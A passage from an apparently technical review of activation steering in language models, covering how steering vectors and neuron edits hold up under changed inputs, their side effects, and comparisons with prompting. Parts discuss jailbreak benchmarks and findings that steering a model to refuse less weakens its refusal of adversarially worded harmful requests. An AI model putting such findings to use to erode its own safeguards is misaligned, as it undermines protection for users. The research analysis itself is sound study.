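| Refusal, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 67 | 75 | 86 | 77 | 48 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 66 | 61 | 61 | 50 |
| Refusal, Gemma-7B | 42 | 58 | 62 | 56 | 48 |

Roles and templates lowered the steered score by about one percentage point on average, though individual cases changed by up to 11 points in either direction. Base64 encoding brought every score close to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. Ding and colleagues report that translation and fewer examples could also reduce the scores.

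The table gives unsteered scores only for the original prompts, so we can't tell how much of each change in score comes from a change in the vector's effect. Models of this size may be unable to read a question in Base64, in which case no vector could help them choose the right answer. The role may also have raised refusal in Llama-2-13B-Chat by itself. The slope used by Tan and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how the answer changes with steering strength on the new prompts.

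Ding and colleagues also give a method a pass for robustness if it retains enough of its original score under the most damaging change. Of the eight combinations of model and method tested on refusal, only difference in means in Gemma-7B passed, and it had the lowest original score. Its score fell from 58% to 48%, which is 83% of the original, while the score in Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 77% to 51%, which is 66%. Both ended up near chance, so the first passed mostly because it started low.

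Their results on unchanged prompts may matter more. On the original questions, all eight combinations failed the requirements for control, which cover the score, the improvement over the unsteered model and consistency across inputs. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that much of the unreliability is there before the inputs change.

### Correct predictions on altered code

Steering has done better at correcting the errors that altered text causes in a model's predictions. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) examines type annotations, which are notes in a program about what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Python and TypeScript let programmers leave some of these out, and the model's task is to fill in a missing one.

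They started with programs for which a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the prediction became wrong. None of these changes affects what the program does. In one 70-line Python file, replacing just the variable name "config" with a meaningless one made a model predict a type called "Repository" instead of a dictionary.

The steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on the original and the altered programs, taken at the last token before the missing type. Adding it to five neighbouring layers corrected 50–60% of the wrong predictions when the tests included all kinds of alteration, and up to 80% when only types had been renamed. The five models had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

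Since every test began with a wrong prediction, any disturbance could have corrected a few by luck. Lucchetti and Guha checked this with random vectors, which did far worse than the steering vectors. Some of the remaining errors were less serious than they seem, because the models often gave a valid but vague type, which counted as wrong. Steering seldom made such answers more precise.

The vectors worked about as well on new programs as on the programs used to build them, though both sets had been altered in the same ways. They also transferred between programming languages. A vector built on TypeScript was nearly as effective on Python as one built on Python, and the reverse was also true. This is much better evidence of transfer than a high rank correlation, because it compares the size of the effect directly.

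The pairs may have helped, because each altered program was nearly identical to its original and had the same correct answer, so the vector could capture little besides the alteration. The task may also be easier than making a model seek power. The model had already shown that it could find the right type, so the vector had to restore that answer, whereas a power-seeking vector has to change the model's answer.

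Each test set had 100 tasks, so a score of 55% could be off by about 10 points by chance. The sets contained only tasks that the models had got wrong, so they can't be used to measure how often the same vector would make a correct prediction wrong. That would matter to anyone who wanted to apply the vector all the time.

Directions for image questions also transferred fairly well. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* moved a subspace between datasets and between combinations of alterations, and its score fell by 0.1 to 6.8 points in the twelve transfers. The subspace therefore seems to be shared. However, the paper chose the layer and strength separately for each target, so a user without examples from the new dataset might see larger losses.

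### Steering compared with prompting

A written instruction is the obvious alternative to a steering vector, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, claim that steering is the more robust of the two. They compared them on SafeEdit, a set of unsafe requests combined with 48 kinds of jailbreak. One instruction was written by hand and the other generated automatically. They also introduced a method of their own, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary) to keep only the relevant parts of a steering vector. The percentages of safe answers were:

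| Model | No control | Better instruction | Difference in means | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained only | 62.3 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 70.4 | 78.7 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 63.7 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

Two instructions are a small sample, and somebody might write a better one. Wang and colleagues therefore turned the instructions into vectors. They ran the instruction-tuned Gemma model on an instruction followed by a space, ran it again on the space alone, and took the difference between the activations at the space. The model gave more safe answers with these vectors than with the instructions they came from. This comparison is fairer because each vector has the same content as its instruction.

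Their explanation is that jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a request. They measured higher and steadier attention to the harmful question with steering than with an instruction. Other text in the prompt competes with an instruction, while a steering vector is added at a fixed layer whatever the prompt contains. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the extra attention causes the refusals.

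Robustness here means that the control continues to work as the attack changes. Wang and colleagues cite other work for the claim that small changes to an instruction can alter its effect. They did not reword the instruction many times and compare the spread of the results with that of steering. A finished vector avoids the wording problem, but its builder still has to choose the wording of the examples. Le and Le show that changes to the user's wording can defeat a vector. They did not search for changes that defeat an instruction, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

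Wang and colleagues also say that steering offers a wider range of control than adding examples to the prompt. Up to 16 examples moved the rate of safe answers between 58.8% and 83.4%, while steering strengths from −10 to 10 moved it between 16.6% and 100%. Part of that range is useless, because at strengths below −8, which should have made the model less safe, the model repeated harmless tokens and the rate rose to 100%. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, since the instruction-tuned Gemma model's text was as fluent with steering as without it.

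Other comparisons with prompting also favour steering, with some exceptions. Lucchetti and Guha found that a vector almost always corrected more type predictions than two worked examples in the prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), steering at all layers with a strength computed for each activation controlled personality traits better than prompting in all three models tested, and all-layer steering with fixed vectors did so in two of them. On IFEval, a test of following specific instructions, adjusting the strength along a single direction could not reproduce the effect of prompting for every type of instruction. These results show how well each method works on a benchmark, not how well it works when the inputs change.

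### Other models and larger ones

Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both Llama and Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. They also found strong correlations on the original prompts when they tested Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

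Results look less uniform in *Steering off Course* by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), who tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two kinds of vector made from worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, forming the past tense or translating a word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten examples, and is added to h on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is the full h from a prompt with five examples, and replaces h on the new prompt.

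Success means recovering the accuracy that the model reaches when it sees five examples. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task that exceeded each share of that accuracy:

| Method | 50% of accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

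The last two rows show best-case results, because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result from a wide search for each combination. The best layer and the number of attention heads needed varied greatly between models and tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. Settings copied from one model to another will therefore often fail.

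All of these tests involve a change of format, because the methods normally take a vector from prompts with examples and apply it to prompts without them. Da Silva and colleagues didn't compare this with other changes of input. Their evidence is about how well a method transfers from one model to another. They also tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers instead of adding a vector. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, made no difference in several later models, and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.

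These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, because the same behaviours can be easiest to steer in two models even if steering works much better in one of them. The vectors also differ, and one that makes a model produce the right capital has to do more than one that shifts its preference between two given answers.

Some methods may work better in larger models. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors "worked decently" in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters. But Le and Le saw some of the largest drops in directional robustness in the 14-billion-parameter model they tested.

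The direct evidence on changed inputs comes from fairly small models. Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, Ding and colleagues up to 13 billion, Wang and colleagues up to 9 billion, and Lucchetti and Guha up to 7 billion. Only Le and Le tested a model as large as 30 billion, and steering had little effect on it.

These five studies also do not follow a steered model through a long conversation. Wang and colleagues say multi-turn dialogue still needs to be validated. Tan and colleagues add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs a letter, but in a conversation one would normally keep adding it as the model writes. Each steered reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so a small effect could build up over many turns, or the accumulating text could outweigh the vector.

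## Does a steering vector keep its side effects small when the inputs change?

An edit can keep its intended effect on new inputs but do more damage there than on the old ones. Most tests would miss this because researchers usually look for side effects on unrelated benchmarks or on inputs like those used to build the vector. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, list twelve earlier steering papers and credit none with checking whether behaviour closely related to the target stays intact when the inputs change.

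### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and keeps unrelated abilities, such as school mathematics. Control specificity means the edit leaves closely related behaviour unchanged. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity means this related behaviour also stays intact when the inputs change.

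The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and used 256 training examples to build each edit. The five methods include the difference in means and a linear probe, which steers along the weights of a trained classifier. Two others find the vector by gradient descent. The supervised steering vector is trained to make wanted answers more likely, while ReFT-r1 trains one direction to both detect and produce the behaviour. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, takes a direction for the target behaviour, subtracts the part it shares with a direction for the related behaviour, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

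Each edit acts at one layer and one token position. Goyal and Daumé used validation data to choose the layer, position and steering strength, balancing changes to the target behaviour against preserving the related behaviour. This tuning favours good control specificity on the original kind of input, but it doesn't protect the related behaviour on other kinds.

### Following the wrong passage

The clearest case concerns a model that answers from memory when it should use a passage in the prompt. One question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship. The Arkansas Razorbacks did, but an altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils, and the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" when there is no passage or when the passage is an irrelevant one about Kentucky's win in 1996.

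The table gives the percentage of wanted answers before and after steering with a difference in means:

| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The other methods gave similar results. Across all five methods, accuracy changed by −7 to +5 percentage points without a passage, but fell by 10 to 25 points with an irrelevant one. In the three smaller models, accuracy with an irrelevant passage was at most 8% under every method.

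Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The difference-in-means vector changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by −5 to +7 points, and scores on school mathematics by at most 2. The supervised vector was an exception in Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered scores by 27 points on MMLU and 17 in mathematics.

The vector makes the model rely more on whatever passage it has, even a useless one, so I would hesitate to call the loss on irrelevant passages a malfunction. For the same reason, a vector that transfers more strongly could do more harm on those passages. Avoiding this would require steering only when the passage is relevant.

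An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the original answer, so a model that replied that the passage doesn't cover 1994 would get no credit, even though that reply is faithful to the text. Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to misleading text, but exact matching can't distinguish misled replies from faithful ones like this.

The training data may also be partly responsible. To protect the related behaviour, Goyal and Daumé added questions without a passage, answered from memory, to the positive examples. They added no irrelevant passages, so every passage in the data was one to follow. In a difference in means, the extra examples don't work as a constraint either. If they make up half of the positive set, the vector is

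v = ½(m₁ − m₂) + ½(m₀ − m₂)

Here m₁ is the mean activation for altered passages with the new answer, m₂ for the same passages with the original answer, and m₀ for questions with no passage and the original answer. The first half of the formula is the intended contrast. The second half unintentionally pushes the model towards the state it has when there is no passage.

### Refusing fewer harmless requests

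Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B to refuse less. Its compliance with harmless requests from the original dataset started at 84% and rose by 4 to 10 points. On OR-Bench-Hard, the set of harmless requests that Eswar and colleagues also used, compliance started at 43%, and the change ranged from a 21-point drop to a 57-point rise, depending on the method.

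Safety here means the share of answers to harmful requests that a separate classifier does not flag. On ordinary harmful requests, safety started at 97% and changed by −10 to +1 points. Under adversarial wording, it started at 55% and fell by 19 to 30 points. The paper's 35–55% drop is the same fall relative to the baseline (19/55 and 30/55). Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and method, safety fell by about 1 point on ordinary harmful requests and 16 points under adversarial wording.

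Some of this contrast comes from the different baseline safety rates. An edit that shifts every request equally towards compliance changes few answers when nearly all of them are safe by a wide margin, and many when the model is close to undecided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe lowered safety from 97% to 87% on ordinary requests and from 55% to 25% under adversarial wording. In log-odds, these falls are 1.6 and 1.3, so the fall under adversarial wording is slightly smaller on that scale. The edit may have weakened refusal about equally in both cases, and the ordinary test may have been too easy to show it.

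That can't be the whole explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, every method raised safety on ordinary harmful requests from 92% to 96% but lowered it under adversarial wording from 60% to between 44% and 50%. The experiment with passages also avoids the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, because both baselines were near 50%. Even so, only one of the scores fell much.

Goyal and Daumé report similar trends when they left out the harmful requests meant to protect refusal. The supervised vector is an exception. In Qwen-2.5-7B, including the harmful requests reduced the vector's loss of safety under adversarial wording from 22 points to 5, but also turned a 36-point gain on OR-Bench-Hard into a 2-point loss. Most of the improvement in safety may therefore have come from weakening the edit.

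### Where the shifted inputs land

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss of safety to adversarial wording, which moves harmful requests closer to harmless ones in activation space. The vector is meant to increase compliance in that region, so it also increases compliance with the harmful requests.

The evidence is a plot of last-token activations in layer 20, reduced to their first two principal components. In it, harmful requests with adversarial wording lie close to harmless ones. But two groups that overlap in these two dimensions may be well separated in the thousands that the plot leaves out, and the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that determine refusal. The plots also show only one layer, while the edits act at layers chosen separately for each method, and no plot covers the experiment with passages.

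The argument also has a gap. Four of the five methods add the same vector to every input, whatever its position, but the position can affect how far the input is from the point where the answer flips. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and steering lowers every score by 2. An ordinary harmful request with a score of 5 drops to 3 and is still refused, while one with adversarial wording and a score of 1 drops to −1, and the model complies. One could test this by measuring each request's position along the steering direction before the edit and checking whether it predicts which refusals fail.

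The sensitivity of the related behaviour can also change from one input to another. In a mathematical appendix, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, treat the intended behaviour and the model's usefulness as two scores that depend on h. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour score and u the gradient of the usefulness score. A small edit αv changes the scores by about α(v·g) and α(v·u). The best direction with no side effect is therefore the part of g perpendicular to u, and its gain per unit of length is

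‖g‖ · |sin θ|

where θ is the angle between g and u. At 90° the restriction costs nothing, and at 30° it halves the gain.

Both gradients are specific to one context. Suppose v = (1, 0) and the usefulness gradient is u = (0, 1) on the original text, so adding αv leaves usefulness unchanged. If u becomes (−0.6, 0.8) on new text, the same edit with α = 2 lowers usefulness by 1.2. Cai and colleagues warn that the best direction can vary between contexts, but they do not prove a limit on how much worse a fixed vector performs as a result.

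Steering one behaviour can affect another even when their directions are dissimilar. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measured the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The similarity of two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

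The similarity between two steering vectors can't fully predict their side effects, because similarity is symmetric and side effects often aren't. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. They pooled six sets of prompts, so they did not measure how side effects change from one set to another. Their result is consistent with a finding in Llama-3.1-8B, where partial orthogonalisation subtracted a refusal direction from the steering vector but safety still fell by 25 points under adversarial wording.

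### The same effect at a higher price

Changing the language gives a more direct view of efficacy and side effects together. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (a different group from the one that tested fact edits), steered Gemma-2-2B to bring 50 concepts into its answers. They set each method's strength on English prompts and then tested it on the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. They compared every score with that of the unsteered model in the same language:

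| Method | Gain in concept, English → others | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| A-PSR (strength varies with the activation) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| FLAS (a trained network moves the activations) | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

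The difference-in-means vector kept 98% of its effect on the concept, but its side effects more than doubled. Judged on efficacy alone, it would have seemed to transfer almost perfectly. On a score that combines all three ratings, the vector kept only 46% of its English gain, compared with 100% for the written instruction.

Across the 13 methods in this comparison, which include prompting and fine-tuning, loss of relevance grew for 11 and loss of fluency for 9. Nine of the 13 steer activations, and among those, loss of relevance grew for 7 and loss of fluency also for 7.

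Inserting an unrelated concept is bound to make answers less relevant, but that doesn't explain why the loss of relevance grew when the concept's presence didn't. The judge's reliability is a weaker point, because the earlier check that Yang and colleagues rely on involved only five people. In that check, the judge's scores agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57). Comparing answers within each language removes any constant bias in the judge, but it could still score steered text more harshly in Korean than in English.

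Yang and colleagues found that, even on ordinary English prompts, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than the written instruction also had greater side effects overall. This was true for both the model with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

### Control at the expense of the task

In many uses, the most important side effect is failure at the task itself. Cai and colleagues built vectors from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to mathematics problems, then used them to shorten a model's reasoning on other problems from the same collection. In Llama-3.1-8B, three steering methods shortened the reasoning by 19–23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to between 30.6% and 33.8%. A written instruction shortened it by 29.6%, with accuracy at 47.2%. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, steering kept accuracy within about 2.5 points of the baseline but shortened the reasoning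 by at most 3.2%.

Cai and colleagues also built vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and applied them, with all settings fixed, to two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. In Qwen3-8B, all five steering methods raised accuracy on the original kind of problem by 1.4 to 2.9 points, but none helped on AMC. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method raised the AMC score from 25% to 35% and lowered the AIME score from 6.7% to 3.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

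A steering vector that improves a model's first decision doesn't necessarily help it finish the task either. Cai and colleagues used steering vectors to help Qwen3-8B choose correctly between calling a software tool, asking for missing information and declining. One vector raised the share of correct first decisions from 32% to 42%, slightly above the 40.5% from prompting. When the user then supplied the missing information, the steered model completed the task in 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model.

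### Side effects of neuron edits

None of these studies reports these side effects for a neuron edit when the inputs change. Yang and colleagues include one method that changes a few selected units, AUSteer, but it is missing from their main comparison across languages, which leaves out methods whose combined score improved by less than 0.1 in English.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows of weight matrices. Again, a test on inputs similar to the original ones gave little indication of how many harmless requests the edited models would refuse on OR-Bench-Hard.

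However, the sizes of the side effects aren't comparable between the two studies. Eswar and colleagues were increasing refusal, while Goyal and Daumé were reducing it. Both used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the same set of harmless requests, yet the unedited model refused 30% of them in one study and failed to comply with 57% in the other, so the models or the scoring must have differed.

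## What happens when neurons and representations are compared on the same task?

Goyal and Daumé tested only directions, and Eswar and colleagues tested only rows of weights, so neither study shows which kind of edit works better. Four other studies test both kinds on the same task. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making a model answer in a chosen language. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* compares ways of making a model carry out a small task, such as naming a country's capital, without showing it any examples. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, try to raise accuracy on reasoning and mathematics questions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, look for the part of an activation vector that holds a particular piece of information, rather than steering the model towards a behaviour. They check each candidate by copying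 it from one prompt's run into another's.

Such a comparison can mislead if one edit had a better training signal or more tuning than the other. It also reveals little about transfer if the test inputs closely resemble the training data. The studies differ on all these points:

| Study | Single unit | How the study chooses units | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLaS-Bench* | Feed-forward neuron | Active in few languages on web text | Questions in 32 languages |
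| *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* | One entry of an attention head's output | Optimised to make the right answer likely | New examples of the same tasks |
| Feng and colleagues | One entry of a head's or feed-forward block's activation | Consistently higher or lower with good answers | Standard question sets and open-ended prompts |
| Mueller and colleagues | One entry of the residual stream or of a head's output | A mask trained on the copying test | New examples, some with new names |

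### Different units under one name

Only *CLaS-Bench* edits neurons in the strict sense. In a feed-forward block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy models. No such function acts on the separate entries of an attention head's output. One could rotate those entries and reverse the rotation in the next matrix without changing the model's answers. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect an individual entry to represent a concept, although training may favour some entries in practice. Much the same is true of the residual stream.

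If a steering vector works better than edits to single entries of the residual stream, that may be because those entries are an arbitrary set of axes. Such a result doesn't show that vectors beat feed-forward neurons, but it is relevant to whether editing a few units can work as well as editing thousands. Changing one entry of an attention head's output adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, as changing a neuron does, because the next matrix multiplies each entry by its own column.

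Feng and colleagues avoid the word "neuron" for this reason. They call each column of a weight matrix an "atomic unit", and its activation is the number that multiplies the column. In the second matrix of a feed-forward block, the columns are the neurons' output vectors, so an atomic unit can be a neuron in the strict sense. But in their example from Llama-2-7B, they edit the block's output, which has one entry for each of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

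### Answering in another language

*CLaS-Bench* uses 70 open questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 32 languages. Native speakers checked the questions in each language. For each target language, the model receives every question in all 32 languages (2,240 prompts) and should always answer in the target language.

To find language-specific neurons, the benchmark uses a method called LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes 10 million tokens of web text per language and measures how often each neuron is active in each language. Rescaling these frequencies so that they add up to 1 gives a share pₗ for each language l, and the method then computes the entropy

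H = −Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of German tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of three other languages. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of about 0.93, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, which have an entropy of 0.33. A neuron that is equally active in all four languages has an entropy of 1.39. The method keeps the neurons with the lowest entropy.

To make the model write German, the edit uses the average activations of the German neurons on German text, and it can also set the neurons of other languages to zero. Doing both worked better than using the averages alone, and selecting 5% of neurons worked slightly better than selecting 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, 5% is about 23,000 neurons.

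The steering vector is the difference in means between the target and source languages, computed from the same amount of web text. It is rescaled to a fixed length and added at one layer.

The score combines two measurements. Forcing, F, is the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier assigns to the target language. Relevance, R, is a rating by another language model, which judges whether the answer is coherent and addresses the question, whatever language it is in. The score is their harmonic mean:

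score = 2FR / (F + R)

An edit with 90% forcing and 20% relevance scores only 33. An edit with no effect still scores above zero because one prompt in 32 is already in the target language. A model that always answers in the language of the question has 3.1% forcing, so with 90% relevance it scores 6.

The averages for the two models were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: forcing | Relevance | Score | Aya-Expanse-8B: forcing | Relevance | Score |
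|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 15.0 |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – | – | – |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |

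In Llama, the vector has a lead of about four points over the neurons. (The Llama scores apply the formula to the average forcing and relevance, while the Aya scores average the results for each language. Averaging by language in Llama gives 81.9 and 77.9, so the lead hardly changes.)

A few languages account for most of this lead. The vector scored higher in 23 languages and the neurons in 8, with one tie, but the median difference was only 1.3 points. More than half of the total difference comes from Danish, Norwegian and Romanian. The table shows these languages, some where the two methods were close or the neurons did better, and the five where both did worst:

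| Target language, Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | Neurons | Better of the two instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 90.1 | 53.7 | 80.6 |
| Norwegian | 88.8 | 69.5 | 63.4 |
| Romanian | 93.0 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| Chinese | 97.6 | 96.2 | 76.6 |
| English | 95.9 | 98.8 | 7.1 |
| Persian | 79.0 | 85.1 | 53.3 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 83.8 |
| Kazakh | 42.1 | 28.7 | 63.7 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 80.3 |
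| Maltese | 15.6 | 20.8 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 7.6 | 38.2 |

In Danish, the neuron edit did poorly on forcing, at 38%, but its answers were as relevant as in most other languages. Related languages share many of the selected neurons, so switching off the Norwegian and Swedish ones may also have switched off some needed for Danish. But the neuron edit scored 89.8 in Swedish, and 93.4 in Danish with Aya, so shared neurons can't be the whole explanation.

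In the five worst languages, a written instruction did much better than either edit, so Llama can write these languages to some extent, but the edits failed to elicit that ability. The two edits can also get similar scores while failing in opposite ways. In Kazakh, the neuron edit switched the language in 71% of cases, but relevance fell to 18%. The vector kept relevance at 61% but switched the language in only 32% of cases.

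The neurons did slightly better than the vector in Aya, with higher scores in 24 of the 32 languages. This contradicts the benchmark's summary that the difference in means consistently outperforms every other method. Aya also followed written instructions reliably, and both instructions scored higher than both edits. In Llama, the instructions did badly partly because the model often didn't follow them, especially when the target was English. For example, it answered in Russian when given a Russian question followed by "Respond in English".

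The neuron edit had lower average relevance than the vector in both models. In Aya, it made the model write Swahili 99.5% of the time, but relevance was only 14%, compared with 78% for the vector. The neuron edit had low relevance in Aya mainly in languages that the model handles poorly even when instructed. In most other languages, its relevance was within a couple of points of the vector's.

The direction that best detects a property can be a poor one for steering, as with the pleasantness directions that Zou and colleagues compared. From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the language of Llama's activations with over 99% accuracy, but steering along the probe's weights switched the language only 34% of the time. However, the data were unequal, because the probes used 100,000 samples per class instead of 10 million tokens. The sparse-autoencoder result may also be too low, because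 the benchmark lists a strength of 5 for it, although 15 worked best in its own search.

*CLaS-Bench* tuned each method separately and does not describe a separate set of questions for tuning. The search covered many layers and strengths for the vector but only a few settings for the neurons, which could have favoured the vector. The best settings also differed sharply between models. The vector worked best at layer 20 with length 5 in Llama, and at layer 4 with length 10 in Aya.

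Unlike the other three studies, this one moves both kinds of edit from web pages to a clearly different kind of text, questions that are mostly in a language other than the target. Both edits still worked in most languages. But the benchmark has no test on text like the web pages, so we can't calculate how much of its effect either edit lost, or whether one lost more than the other.

### Choosing units by optimisation

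The method for finding language-specific neurons counts when each neuron is active but never tests whether editing the selected neurons has the right effect. The method in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (DSI) tests this repeatedly. Its units are the entries of all attention heads' outputs at the last token, and the three models tested have between 69,632 and 147,456 of them.

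For example, to make a model translate English words into French, DSI starts with prompts that contain ten worked translations and prompts that contain none. For each unit i, it computes the difference dᵢ between the average activations on the two sets. It also computes the gradient gᵢ, which estimates how quickly the right answer's logit would rise as the unit's activation increases on a prompt without examples. The product gᵢdᵢ estimates how much the logit would change if the unit's activation moved to the level it would have with worked examples. DSI first selects the n units with the largest products. Because ordinary gradients in deep networks can be erratic, it uses a modified calculation that gives steadier estimates.

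These gradient estimates can be badly wrong when units interact. Suppose the logit is the product of two activations, a and b, both equal to 1. Raising either one by 2 adds 2 to the logit, so the estimated effect of raising both is 4. The real effect is 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. Recalculating the gradient after raising a changes the estimate for b to 6, which gives the correct total of 2 + 6 = 8. In Llama 3.2, some of the 16 units with the highest estimates for translation lowered the right answer's logit when changed alone.

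DSI therefore refines its first selection for up to 50 steps to make the right answer as probable as possible on training prompts without examples. At each step it recalculates the effects, adjusts the strength of every unit and may swap units, keeping at most n. It repeats the search ten times from slightly different starting points.

The comparison covers twelve tasks, half of which require the model to produce something that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital, and half to pick a word from the prompt. Accuracy counts only the first token of the answer. The dense competitor is the function vector, which Da Silva and colleagues also tested. Averaged over the twelve tasks, accuracy in per cent was:

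| Edit | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Function vector at its best layer | 60 | 38 | – |
| 64 units, no refinement | 69.5 | 59 | 73 |
| 64 units, refined | 93.5 | 92.5 | 91 |
| 2,560–4,096 units, no refinement | 84.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| 2,560–4,096 units, refined | 94.5 | 94 | 94 |

(Gemma 3 has an extra normalisation layer that rules out ordinary function vectors.)

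Sixty-four units are fewer than 0.1% of those available, and on many tasks 4 to 32 were enough. Using thousands of units instead of 64 raised accuracy by 13.5 to 22.5 points without refinement and by 1 to 3 points with it. Refinement added 18 to 33.5 points at 64 units. The advantage over the function vector therefore comes mostly from fitting the edit to the right answers, not from sparsity, and using so few units lowers accuracy only slightly once the edit is fitted well.

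A function vector's entries aren't adjusted to improve answers on prompts without examples, while DSI trains on exactly the format that the tests use. A fair test of sparsity would optimise a dense vector with the same objective on the same prompts, but the twelve-task comparison doesn't include one. Optimising the strengths of 64 randomly chosen units would also help show how much the selection matters.

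Spreading the units over several layers helped mainly when there were few units. With 64 or more, units from a single layer could also work well.

None of the twelve tasks tests a distribution shift. Each task's examples were split in half for training and testing, and both halves use the same question-and-answer layout. A country missing from the training half is a new input, but the task, language and format stay the same. The high accuracy could depend on details of that layout, and fitting the edit could make this more likely. The twelve-task results also don't cover side effects on other tasks.

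### Dense edits that also use optimisation

A second experiment with DSI comes closer to a fair comparison. It uses AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which an edit must bring a concept, such as references to music, into answers to unrelated instructions. The concepts come from short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2. A language model rates each answer for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency, much as in the language test by Yang and colleagues. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

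AxBench includes dense methods trained on examples by gradient descent, such as ReFT-r1, which Goyal and Daumé also tested. In the original AxBench results, written instructions generally beat steering, and sparse-autoencoder features did poorly against simple steering baselines.

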